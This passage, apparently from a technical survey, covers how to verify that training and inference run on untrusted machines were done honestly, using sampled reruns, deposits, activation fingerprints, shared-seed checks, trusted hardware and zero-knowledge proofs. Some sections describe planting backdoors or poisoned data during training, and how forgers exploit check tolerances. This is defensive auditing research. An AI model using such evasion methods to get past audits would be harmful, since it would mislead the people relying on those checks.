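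The log is also large. It took 18 to 22 megabytes per step for GPT-2, a very small model, and each step covered only 512 tokens. At about 40 kilobytes per token, a run on 10 billion tokens would produce roughly 400 terabytes of rounding decisions. The auditor needed only about 20 of the tens of millions of entries per step, but no one could tell in advance which ones.

### Rerunning a random sample

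Repeating everything at least doubles the bill, so most newer systems rerun a sample. Call a step false if its recorded result doesn't follow from its starting state. If a checker reruns a random share p of the steps, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Share rerun | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps | 1,000 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
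| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Checking a random sample of steps works very well against trainers who skip some of them. A trainer who skips 10% of the steps has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of passing 50 random checks, whether the run has ten thousand steps or ten million. In a run of ten million steps, 50 checks add 0.0005% to the computation. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) confirmed a formula of this kind in experiments on very small models.

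Rerunning a sample of training steps works badly against an attacker who needs only a few steps. The attacker could alter the weights once and train honestly from then on, leaving a single false step. Adding harmful text to the training data may not take many steps either. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in 2025 that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples, so the poisoned share of a run shrinks as the run grows, and a fixed number of checks becomes less likely to find it.

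The trainer must commit to all its results before anyone draws the sample. Nguyen and colleagues take the random numbers from a source that doesn't exist until after the trainer has committed, such as the next block of a blockchain. The checker also needs a saved state to start each rerun from.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calculates the overhead of these saved states for a million-step fine-tuning job that updates 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. Saving the state after every step would take about 100 terabytes, but saving it every 2,000 steps takes 50 gigabytes. When a committee of five checks 5% of the run, saving less often also lowers the overhead multiple from 16.5 to 1.14. The higher figure is mostly due to the number of states the committee has to load and authenticate.

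The reported overhead of 14% is a little surprising, because five members who each rerun 5% of the steps should add 25%. The lower figure implies that a rerun step took only slightly more than half as long as an original one. For planning, 25% is the safer figure.

Saved states would be a bigger problem for a run like Covenant-72B. Besides the shared weights, each peer stores its own unsent changes and AdamW's two running averages. At 4 bytes per value, these three sets of values come to 864 gigabytes for 72 billion parameters. A checker with a 500-megabit-per-second connection would need almost four hours to download them, to check a round that lasted about 20 minutes.

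### Deposits

A network can make sampling more effective by taking a deposit from each trainer and keeping it if a check fails. Let D be the deposit, g the gain from cheating and p the chance of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss exceeds the expected gain:

pD > (1 − p)g

If the $2,000 plain run from the first section has 10,000 steps, each step costs 20 cents. The checker reruns 1% of them. A trainer who fakes one step saves 20 cents and gets caught 1% of the time, so the deposit must exceed 99 × $0.20 = $19.80. A trainer who fakes 1,000 steps saves $200 but is almost certain to get caught, so a deposit of one cent would be enough. Faking a single step requires the largest deposit to deter, so $20 is enough to deter any amount of skipped work. The checks add about $20 to the bill.

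Suppose someone offers the trainer $10,000 to plant a backdoor in a single step. The deposit would have to exceed 99 × $10,000 = $990,000, almost 500 times the price of the run. A $10,000 deposit would be enough if the checker reran half of all steps, but that would raise v to 0.5. No affordable deposit would deter a government or a competitor that cares more about the sabotage than about money, so the only safe choice in that case is to rerun every step.

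Su and colleagues' version of the condition also includes the payment that a caught trainer loses and the risk that an honest one fails the check. In their example, the required deposit is $2,436 if the committee checks 1% of the run, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. Going from 1% to 5% raises the committee's bill by only $5, so very low checking rates are a poor choice for anyone short of capital. The deposit isn't spent, but honest trainers can still lose it. If they fail 0.5% of audits, as Su and colleagues assume, and lose the full $493 each time, that adds about $2.50 to the cost of the average job.

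Deposits also require someone who can be trusted to decide when to take them. OVIG assumes that most of the committee is honest and that trainers act to maximize their own payoff.

### Accepting results that are close enough

The idea of logging a run so that others can rerun parts of it became popular with *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer records intermediate weights, the data used between them and the settings. A verifier then reruns some stretches. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) puts the rule formally, a log is valid if at every recorded step

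distance(recorded weights, recomputed weights) ≤ ε

where the tolerance ε allows for honest differences between machines. Checking every stretch would be as expensive as training, so according to Arun and colleagues, verifiers picked the ones with the largest changes in the weights, on the assumption that honest training makes small ones.

Later researchers showed that an adversary can construct logs that pass this test with less computation than honest training requires. This is largely because a forger can exploit whatever tolerance the test allows for honest rounding differences. Saving states less often makes the problem worse, because those differences add up between saves and the tolerance has to grow with them. The logs are also large. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving GPT-2's weights at every step would take 2.78 gigabytes per step, more than 140 times the size of their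 rounding log.

Su and colleagues tested the effect of longer stretches of training between saved states on a 4-billion-parameter model. They let an attacker change the training as much as a check of this type would tolerate. None of the attacks succeeded with one step between saved states, but all of them did with 2,000. Their own method resisted every attack at both settings. It compares gradients instead of weights, and it uses the whole spread of the differences because a single distance can hide a large change in a few values.

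The team calibrated the system's tolerance on ten types of GPU, and when they reused a tolerance in a new setting, it rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches of training. This is good evidence that tolerance-based checks can be repaired, although the team tested its own system and claims to catch only deviations that show up in the gradients.

Comparing statistics can't replace rerunning parts of the training. Nguyen and colleagues first compared a trainer's gradient statistics with those from the verifier's own training run. This exposed strong tampering but missed fabricated records that reused statistics from genuine records. Only rerunning stretches of the training caught them. The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mostly for the verifier's own run. Each set of spot checks took less than 1.5 seconds.

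### Moving the checker next to the trainer

Sending saved states to a distant checker adds a lot of overhead, so two systems from 2026 rerun the samples where the data already are. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program on the trainer's own machine that fingerprints the weights and data at every update and replays 1% of updates on the spot. For a 2-billion-parameter model split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long, so v is about 0.19, and used at most 1.11 times the memory.

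But the trainer controls that machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the checking program and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it. That assumption may be good enough for a public ranking of research models, their main intended use, but it is a weak basis for security against a well-funded opponent with unlimited access to the program.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that relies on trusted hardware instead. It is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. The trusted execution environments on ordinary processors are too small and slow to train a large model, so the company trains on normal GPUs and uses the trusted hardware only for checks.

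AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The company saves the values that pass between blocks, along with some of the weights and optimizer states, and sends the customer hashes of them. Later the customer picks blocks at random, and the trusted hardware reruns each one and checks that the result matches the saved values within a tolerance. Because one block's output is the next one's input, the blocks form a linked record of the whole run.

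The table gives the results for 2,048 training samples.

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 8 steps | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
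| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

The 11 to 36% range covers only these two language models. The increase reached 83% for the smaller vision models that Jin and colleagues tested. Hashing, which stalls the GPUs, usually accounts for most of the extra time.

Storage may be the larger expense. At the same rate, fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on a million samples would produce 87 to 148 terabytes. Storing that for a month would cost about $1,700 to $3,000, assuming $20 per terabyte. The plain run would take about 16 hours on the same machine, which would cost about $250 if the machine had eight GPUs at $2 an hour each. The company should therefore ask the customer to choose blocks soon after training ends, and then delete the rest.

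The 11 to 36% figure also excludes the checks. With the middle block size, the Llama run has about 128 blocks. Checking all of them would take 1.7 hours of trusted-hardware time, while the training itself took 63 seconds. Checking a 10% sample would take about 10 minutes. Several processors can share this work, and it doesn't use any GPUs.

Jin and colleagues' detection rates follow the sampling formula closely. If the company skips a quarter of the steps, a customer who checks 5% of the blocks catches it 87% of the time. If the company changes 10% of the parameters in a single step, the change may affect only one block, in which case the customer has to check half the blocks for a 50% chance of finding it.

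Poisoned data are easier to find because they enter the model only through the first layers. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, checking a random 20% of all blocks gave a 36% chance of detection, while checking 10% of the input blocks gave a 98% chance. The best sample therefore depends on which attack the customer fears most, and the customer should keep secret which blocks it will check until the company has committed to its records.

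AFTUNE users still have to trust the maker of the protected hardware. Xia and colleagues suggest keeping the commitments but replacing the trusted rerun with zero-knowledge proofs of the sampled steps.

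## Running and checking inference on machines owned by strangers

Inference is easier than training to distribute across strangers' machines because the weights don't change and machines that answer different users don't need to communicate with each other. The learning penalty L is 1, so the overhead comes from moving data between machines and checking that a stranger ran the right model.

### A model that fits at one site

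If every site can hold the whole model, decentralizing inference mostly requires routing. A dispatcher sends each question to a site with free capacity, which sends back a few kilobytes of text. Routing may delay the start of an answer by tens of milliseconds, but it doesn't slow down the tokens that follow, so the overhead multiple can stay close to 1.

Whether a site can run a model depends on how much memory it has. At 16 bits per weight, a 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes, which a few consumer GPUs can provide. Beam, with 501.3 billion parameters, needs about a terabyte.

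### Layers spread over the internet

If no single site can hold the model, the operators have to split its layers into stages at different sites, as Pluralis does for training. Inference then has two phases. In prefill, the machines process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the prompt passes through the stages only once. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the first stage can't start on a token until the last stage has produced the previous one and sent it back.

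With eight stages and 50 milliseconds for each hop, including the hop back to the start, a token takes

8 × 50 ms = 400 ms

so one user gets at most 2.5 tokens per second, however fast the GPUs are. A 500-token answer takes more than three minutes.

Serving many users at once helps the network more than it helps any of them. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, break down the time for one hop as

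network delay + (users in the batch × data per user) / bandwidth

At a layer width of 8,192 and 16 bits per value, each user adds 131,072 bits to each hop, which take 2.2 milliseconds to send at 60 Mbps. Sharing a batch among 20 users lengthens a hop from 52 milliseconds to about 94, which slows each user to 1.3 tokens per second. But the chain can work on eight such batches at once, one per stage, for a total of about 210 tokens per second.

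Chen and colleagues measured the effect on LLaMA-30B, split across three consumer GPUs with 32 requests in a batch. In a data center, network communication took 10 milliseconds, or 17.8% of inference time. With the GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, it took 58 milliseconds, or 56.6%. By these figures, the same work took 1.8 times as long, which makes u about 0.55. The true overhead is probably higher, because if all 32 requests move along the chain together, only one of the three GPUs works at a time, even in the data center.

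Each hop carried 416 kilobytes. At the measured link speeds of 331 and 76.5 Mbps, the two transfers take about 55 milliseconds, which is nearly all of the reported network time. Bandwidth was therefore the bottleneck between these nearby states, though latency would be the bottleneck for small batches sent between continents.

Chen and colleagues built BloomBee to reduce both. It puts more layers on each machine so that there are fewer hops. To make room, it moves part of the KV cache (values stored for earlier tokens so that they needn't be recomputed) from the GPU to ordinary memory. It leaves out machines whose slow links would add more time than their GPUs save. It also divides each batch so that a GPU can compute one part while another is in transit. BloomBee's throughput was up to 1.76 times that of earlier systems. It is designed for work that isn't urgent, such as processing large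 collections of documents.

Speculative decoding can also reduce the delay. A small draft model guesses several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts four tokens per pass, the 2.5 tokens per second in the example become 10. But the guesses also have to travel between the stages, and Chen and colleagues found that over slow links this extra traffic could make throughput lower than with no guessing. BloomBee therefore drops the least promising guesses before sending them.

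Volunteers have run such chains for years. Petals, the best-known early system, served the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model on consumer GPUs at about one step per second, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). *Parallax* (2025) describes a newer system, tested on volunteers' machines with models of up to tens of billions of parameters. It criticizes Petals for having no global scheduling of requests. Better scheduling can shorten the chain or avoid its slowest links, but every token must still pass through the whole chain.

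The model described in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) could avoid this delay because it refines a whole output at once, so data pass along the chain only once per answer. In the eight-stage example, the network delay for 500 tokens would fall from 200 seconds to 0.4. Toth and Oprisa tested serving with a 75.8-billion-parameter configuration on three hosts, but their evidence on quality comes from much smaller models, which reached a loss of 1.36 compared with 1.32 for a standard model. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't speed up existing ones.

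### Reinforcement learning

Slow inference does little harm when nobody is waiting for the answer, as in reinforcement learning. There, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, and the machines that do it don't need to communicate with each other.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with permissionless contributors. The run had three kinds of machine:

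- Inference workers, some of them with consumer GPUs, downloaded the current weights and generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems.
- Validators checked that the workers had used the right model.
- Trusted machines in a central location computed the updates and sent new weights to the workers through relay servers.

The workers kept generating with slightly outdated weights while the trainer computed the next update, so Jaghouar and colleagues report no communication overhead. But the overhead depends on the worker's connection. At 16 bits per weight, each new version of the model is 64 gigabytes and takes 17 minutes to download at 500 Mbps or 2.4 hours at 60 Mbps. The network usually rejected attempts made with weights that were too outdated, so a worker on a slow connection could have much of its work discarded. This raises R in the accounting formula.

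Inference workers supplied most of the compute, even though training on a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it. This is because decode leaves much of a GPU's computing capacity unused, and some attempts are useless for training, such as those at a problem the model always solves. At a four-to-one ratio of inference to training, strangers could do 80% of the work while the trainer stays in one data center. This setup is less decentralized than Covenant-72B's, because whoever owns the trainer can stop the run.

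### Why checking can be faster than generating

A dishonest provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model or compressing the KV cache. Answers can also be wrong without any dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation in which some companies serving the Kimi K2 model reached only 61 to 72% similarity to a reference version. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

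Regenerating an answer and comparing the text is not a reliable check, because honest machines round numbers differently and one changed token alters everything after it. In a test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token.

The checker already has the finished answer, so it can read the prompt and the answer together in one prefill pass. This takes as many FLOP as generating the answer, but it is faster because decode fetches the weights from memory for every new token, while prefill uses each fetched weight for many tokens.

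Estimates of the saving vary widely. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, and *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking takes about 1% of the compute used for inference. Karvonen and colleagues say that prefill often has only 3 to 5 times the throughput of decode. Batching probably explains the difference, because a provider that generates for many users at once already shares each fetch of the model's weights among them. A cautious estimate is that checking an answer takes 20 to 33% of the compute needed to generate it. If the checker picks 5% of answers at random, v is 1 to 1.7%.

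### Activation fingerprints

INTELLECT-2's validators used TOPLOC, an activation fingerprint designed by Ong and colleagues. After every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. TOPLOC uses the largest values because rounding differences affect them least. The checker recomputes the activations with a prefill pass and compares its largest values with the provider's.

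The provider stores the values as a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions, because a list would also need the positions, which take up more space than the values themselves. The checker evaluates the polynomial at the positions of its own largest values. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of 2 bytes each, and with 2 more bytes for decoding, the fingerprint takes up 258 bytes. By comparison, storing all the activations for 32 tokens of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 kilobytes.

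The comparison allows for the small rounding differences that honest providers produce. In tests with different GPU types, the average difference between the digits of matching values was at most 6.3 units, and TOPLOC rejects an answer if the average exceeds 10. On 2,000 prompts, it accepted every honest answer and rejected every answer from a different model. It also rejected every answer to a secretly altered prompt. Even with no errors in 2,000 trials, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.15%, or 150 false accusations per 100,000 honest answers. A network that takes deposits from providers should therefore require more than one failed check before penalizing them.

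Jaghouar and colleagues report that making TOPLOC fingerprints reduced the workers' throughput by only about 1%. But the margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model is thin, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold misses such small changes.

The second, more serious weakness is that a fingerprint shows only that the right model read the text, not that it wrote it. A provider could generate an answer with a small model, run one prefill pass of the large model over it, and submit a perfect fingerprint. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore checked the probability the large model assigned to each token, because text from a smaller model contains more tokens that the large model would almost never generate. They also rejected answers that ended at an implausible point, since a worker can save computation by stopping early.

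Checkers may cheat too, because if nearly all providers are honest, a checker can report "correct" every time without doing any work. In Wang and colleagues' system, each checker commits to its verdict and computed activations before a random draw determines which activations it must reveal. The system also gives checking jobs and ordinary jobs to the same machines in the same form, so a worker usually can't tell them apart. It needs only one honest checker per answer, but it relies on a central scheduler to assign the work.

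### Comparing tokens under a shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues check how the provider chose each token. A language model scores each possible next token, and the software picks one partly at random. Most modern systems do this by adding random noise to every score and choosing the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that starts the random number generator. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same noise, and over 98% of their tokens match exactly.

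For each token, the checker calculates

divergence = highest total − total of the provider's token

using its own scores and the shared noise. Suppose the highest total is 12.40. If the provider's token has a total of 12.39, rounding easily explains the choice. If its total is 9.10, the provider probably ran something else. A few large differences can have innocent causes, so the checker caps each one and averages over many tokens.

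Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, roughly the chance that a dishonest sample gets a worse score than an honest one. For a model secretly rounded to 4 bits, the AUC exceeded 0.999 within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one mixture-of-experts model served on several GPU types, the standard method couldn't reliably detect a small increase in randomness (a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0). A single answer can expose crude cheating, but to detect subtler changes the checker has to pool many answers, and the result then applies to the provider as a whole.

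Karvonen and colleagues' method adds no compute for the provider, because the checker uses the output tokens as evidence. The provider must accept a seed from the customer and disclose how its software picks tokens, and the checker needs the model's weights. Without shared seeds, customers can still test a provider by asking it to choose the most likely token every time, but a dishonest provider could recognize such requests and use the right model only for them. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested their method on providers that use speculative decoding.

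The paper offers a second method for when the seed isn't available. The provider and the checker each compress their activations with a random projection, which replaces thousands of values with a few weighted sums. This detects 4-bit rounding from just 2 tokens and sends 25 to 75% less data than existing fingerprints. Like TOPLOC, it can't be used to identify who wrote the text, so the paper recommends using both methods when the stakes are high.

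### Opening part of a committed trace

All the checks so far require someone to run the model again. A customer with a laptop can't do that, which makes the random-path protocol from the first section attractive. The provider commits to an answer's internal values, and the customer checks a random path through them, recomputing one value per layer from the values that feed into it.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, compared this protocol with zkLLM, a system for full cryptographic proofs, on Llama-2-7B:

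| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s to prove |
| Customer's time | 12.44 ms | 2.36 s |
| Data sent | about 3.4 MB | 183 KB |

The provider's work is about 67,000 times faster, but committing could still add a fifth or more to prefill time. The test used a 64-token text, which the same GPU probably takes 15 to 30 milliseconds to read.

The protocol gains this speed by giving a weaker guarantee. In experiments, it could tell apart even closely related models, such as Llama-2-7B and its chat version, although that test used only 25 texts. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge internal values that would lead to a false answer, but none of their forgeries came close to passing on any of about 3.5 million random paths.

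Small forgeries are harder to catch. If a cheater alters a single value in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through it. A 50% chance of catching the change would take about 2,800 paths of 3.4 megabytes each, or almost 10 gigabytes. The openings also reveal some of the weights, so the protocol in its current form doesn't suit a company that wants to keep its model secret.

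### Repeating the exact rounding

Every tolerance for honest rounding leaves a cheater some room. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most checks don't need one. The order in which a GPU adds numbers nearly always follows from its setup, so a checker who knows the setup can reproduce every bit. The provider has to record:

- the type of GPU
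- the exact weights, in the format it used
- how it split the model among GPUs
- the versions of all the software
- the number of requests it processed together at each step (the batch size)

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the record includes just one extra whole number per step. The provider can keep running its usual software at full speed. An earlier approach made results independent of batch size but reduced throughput by about 20%. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from its newer version of that approach.

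With these conditions fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different cards of the same type. Some models with weights rounded to integers were exceptions, because the software let GPU threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the arithmetic of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. In a test of one attention block on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million values matched. The program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, a category that includes most frontier models.

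The checker can't use the prefill shortcut here, because prefill and decode round differently. To reproduce an answer exactly, it has to repeat the decode steps at the recorded batch size. Random sampling keeps this affordable. Cankaya's example is a checker that reruns 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens per day from a model with 100 billion active parameters:

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

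If the provider misreports 0.1% of its sequences, the checker has a 96% chance of finding at least one. Three large server processors could do the arithmetic in a day, but the overhead of imitating a GPU raises that to about thirty processors.

The check allows no tolerance, so the result is either pass or fail. An honest provider that records the wrong software version will fail, and some false records will pass. For example, batch size affected prefill results only for texts up to about 4,000 tokens, so a provider could misstate it for longer texts without being caught.

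### Trusted hardware

Most of these checks require the checker to read the customer's prompt, and the verdict may come long after the answer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids both problems. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The customer encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and the program inside decrypts it and runs the model. The hardware then signs a hash of the prompt, a hash of the answer and a one-time number that prevents the reuse of old signatures. The signature also identifies the program that ran.

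The attestation covers the weights only if the program contains their fingerprint or checks it when loading them. Otherwise, an approved program could run with the wrong model. The signature also does not show that the program is free of bugs.

Chan and colleagues put the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 at about 15%, a figure they took from other work. Their own results come from simulations, so 15% is only a rough guide. The slowdown also depends on the model and the batch size. If it comes mainly from encrypting data entering and leaving the GPU, large models and long answers should be affected less, because they do more computing for each byte transferred. A model split among several GPUs could be affected more. Operators can get a more reliable figure by measuring the slowdown on their own workload.

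TEEs are less convincing on a stranger's machine than in a guarded data center, because the person who might cheat has physical access to the hardware. Chan and colleagues acknowledge side-channel attacks such as Spectre and Foreshadow, which recover secrets from traces that a processor leaves in its caches. An owner can also attach probes to the memory wiring, disturb the power supply to cause errors, or try to extract the signing key from the chip. An attestation can't rule out any of these attacks. With a stolen key, the owner could sign answers from any model, and the signatures would look valid.

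As a safeguard, Chan and colleagues propose demanding a zero-knowledge proof for a random 1% of answers, and say that this preserves 99% of normal throughput. Their own cost formula suggests otherwise. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much compute as the answer, which is at the low end of their estimates, the average cost is

1.15 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11.15

times that of a plain run. To keep the proofs to 1% of the compute, the network could demand only one for every 100,000 answers. Spot checks by fingerprint or shared seed would be far cheaper, but the checker would have to see those prompts.

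Customers who hide their prompts with cryptography instead of trusted hardware can check the provider's work with little extra computation, as Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. The customer inserts a few test tokens, whose correct outputs are already known, at secret positions in the prompt. The provider can't see which tokens are tests, so it has to run the right model on nearly all of them. When it did, rounding changed the test outputs by at most 10.9 on the measure Pal and colleagues used, while a single step of fine-tuning changed them by at least 471. With one form of encrypted inference, the method was about 15 times faster than the leading zero-knowledge proof for Llama-2-7B. It is still far slower than ordinary inference, so it makes sense only for customers who need the secrecy anyway.

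### Choosing a method

Statistical checks add little to the cost of running a model that fits at one site. Fingerprints add 1%, and checking 5% of answers at a third of the cost of generating them adds 1.7%, so the overhead multiple is about 1.03. If the layers are spread over the internet and u is 0.55, as in the three-state test, the multiple with the same checks is about 1.9, and nearly all of the overhead comes from the network.

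The table's entries are the cost of checking an answer relative to the cost of generating it, except for those given as times. "Challenge period" refers to the refereed dispute described in the first section, in which anyone may rerun an answer and object.

| Method | What a pass shows | What it relies on | Cost to provider | Cost per checked answer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation fingerprint | The right model read the text | An honest checker with the weights | about 1% | 1–33% | one prefill pass |
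| Shared random seed | The right model probably wrote the text | A shared seed and known sampling software | none | 1–33% | 300 to 5,000 tokens or more |
| Random path through a committed trace | The provider didn't simply run another model | Forged values being hard to find | 5.8 ms (7B model, 64 tokens) | 12 ms, no GPU | almost none |
| Bit-exact rerun | The recorded setup gave exactly this result | Complete records and a fixed order of addition | almost none | about 100% on the same GPU, more on ordinary processors | up to a day with daily sampling |
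| TEE | An approved program produced the answer | The chip maker, and an owner who can't break the chip | about 15% (H100, rough) | almost none | almost none |
| Challenge period | Nobody proved the answer wrong | At least one honest party who reruns it | almost none without a dispute | about 100% | typically 7 days |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated computation gave this answer | The mathematics | 388 s (7B model) | 2.4 s | minutes |

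## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a customer verify an answer without trusting a chip maker or relying on an honest checker, but the provider needs far more computing to produce the proof than to produce the answer.

### Turning a forward pass into equations

Zero-knowledge proofs of inference use exact equations between whole numbers, so the provider first has to convert the model's values to whole numbers. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes the first proof system designed for large language models. The system multiplies every weight and activation by 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and rounds the result, so a weight of 0.7312 becomes 47,920. For LLaMA-2-13B, this raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) negligibly, from 6.520 to 6.528.

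The prover then does all its arithmetic modulo a large prime, which means it divides each sum or product by the prime and keeps the remainder. This number system is a finite field. With the prime 101, for example, 60 + 50 gives 9, and −3 becomes 98. The prime in zkLLM is close to 2²⁵⁴, far larger than any of the model's own values.

The provider runs the rounded model and keeps every intermediate value. These values are the witness, and the provider must prove that they satisfy an equation for every operation in the model.

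Some operations take many equations to express. Comparison is one, because a finite field has no notion of larger and smaller, as DeStefano, Golub and colleagues note in *Spain*. To show that one 16-bit number is at least as large as another, a prover typically writes their difference as 16 bits, proves that each bit is 0 or 1, and proves that the bits add up to the difference. That takes 17 equations, while a processor makes the comparison in one instruction. *Spain* puts the overhead of general-purpose provers at 100,000 to a million times the plain computation. Provers for language models have lower overhead because they use one technique for matrix products and another for everything that isn't simple arithmetic.

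### Sumcheck on four terms

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that such a sum is right, without the verifier adding up the terms. Take four activations (1, 2, 3, 4) and four weights (2, 5, 3, 6). The prover claims that

1×2 + 2×5 + 3×3 + 4×6 = 45

Two bits, x and y, number the four positions as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formula A = 1 + 2x + y then gives the four activations, and B = 2 + x + 3y gives the four weights. Both formulas also have values at other points, such as x = 5, and the check relies on those values.

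1. The prover adds up A × B for y = 0 and y = 1 and leaves x open. It sends the result, 12 + 17x + 4x². The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 12 and 33, and confirms that they add up to 45.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 12 + 85 + 100 = 197, so the prover must now show that the terms with x = 5 add up to 197.
3. The prover sets x = 5, leaves y open and sends 77 + 40y + 3y². At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 77 and 120, which add up to 197.
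4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, and gets 77 + 160 + 48 = 285. It only has to confirm that A × B equals 285 at this one point. It does, since A = 15 and B = 19.

If the prover had claimed 46, it would have needed a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 46, such as 12 + 18x + 4x². At x = 5 this gives 202 instead of 197, so the prover would have had to defend another false claim in the next round. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of x, and the verifier picks x from about 2²⁵⁴ values, so a cheating prover has almost no chance of reaching a true statement by luck.

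The last step needs the weights, which the verifier doesn't have. But the provider has published a commitment to them and can "open" it by proving that the committed weights give B = 19 at the chosen point. For LLaMA-2-13B, making the commitment took 986 seconds and produced 11 megabytes, but the provider makes it only once and reuses it for every answer. The activations come from the previous layer, so A = 15 can become the claim for the next sumcheck to prove, and so on back to the prompt. A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the answer, but that model may still be a weak one.

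An opening also leaks information. The value 19 is a known combination of the four weights, so four such values from different proofs would usually reveal all four weights. Zero-knowledge versions mask these values with random numbers. *Sable* (2026) describes a prover that leaves this protection out of its main proof, which suits models with public weights. If the weights were secret, about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

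Doubling the number of terms in a sum adds only one round, so longer sums add little work for the verifier. A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. A single sumcheck can also cover a whole matrix product, because the verifier can check a random combination of all its entries. Multiplying a 2,048 × 4,096 matrix by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes 34 billion multiplications, but the two matrices and their product have only 34 million entries in total. The prover's work grows with the number of entries, so proving the product takes far fewer operations than computing it.

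### Lookup tables for softmax and other functions

Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It uses exponentials, which sumcheck can't handle directly, so the prover shows that every input–output pair in the witness appears in a fixed table of correct pairs.

Sun and colleagues do this with fractions. Suppose the table contains 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the prover used the values 3, 5 and 3. It used 3 twice and 5 once, so for every X

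1/(X+3) + 1/(X+5) + 1/(X+3) = 2/(X+3) + 1/(X+5)

The left side has a term for each value used, and the right side has a term for each table entry, multiplied by how often the prover used it. If the prover had used 4, which isn't in the table, no set of counts could make the two sides equal for every X. The verifier picks a random X, and sumchecks show that the two sides are equal at that X. If the table represents a function, the prover first merges each input and its output into one number.

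A single table of exponentials would be far too large, but an exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. For example, exp(−2.37) = exp(−2) × exp(−0.3) × exp(−0.07), so three tables of ten entries each can replace one table of a thousand. zkLLM splits each input into five 16-bit pieces and uses five tables of 65,536 entries each in place of one table of 2⁸⁰. To avoid the division in softmax, the prover shifts each row of scores by a constant so that the exponentials add up to 1, and the verifier then only has to check the total.

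These lookups can take longer than all the matrix products. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), proving a 512-token forward pass through models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters took 41 to 59 seconds. Softmax accounted for 56 to 64% of that time, while the layers that contain most of the weights took 4 to 6 seconds. Softmax needs an exponential for each pair of tokens in each attention head. OPT-1.3B, with 32 heads, needs 32 × 512 × 512 = 8.4 million of them in every layer, and doubling the length of the text quadruples that number.

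### Four causes of the cost

If matrix products take fewer operations to prove than to compute, the overhead must come from elsewhere. Xia and colleagues name four causes.

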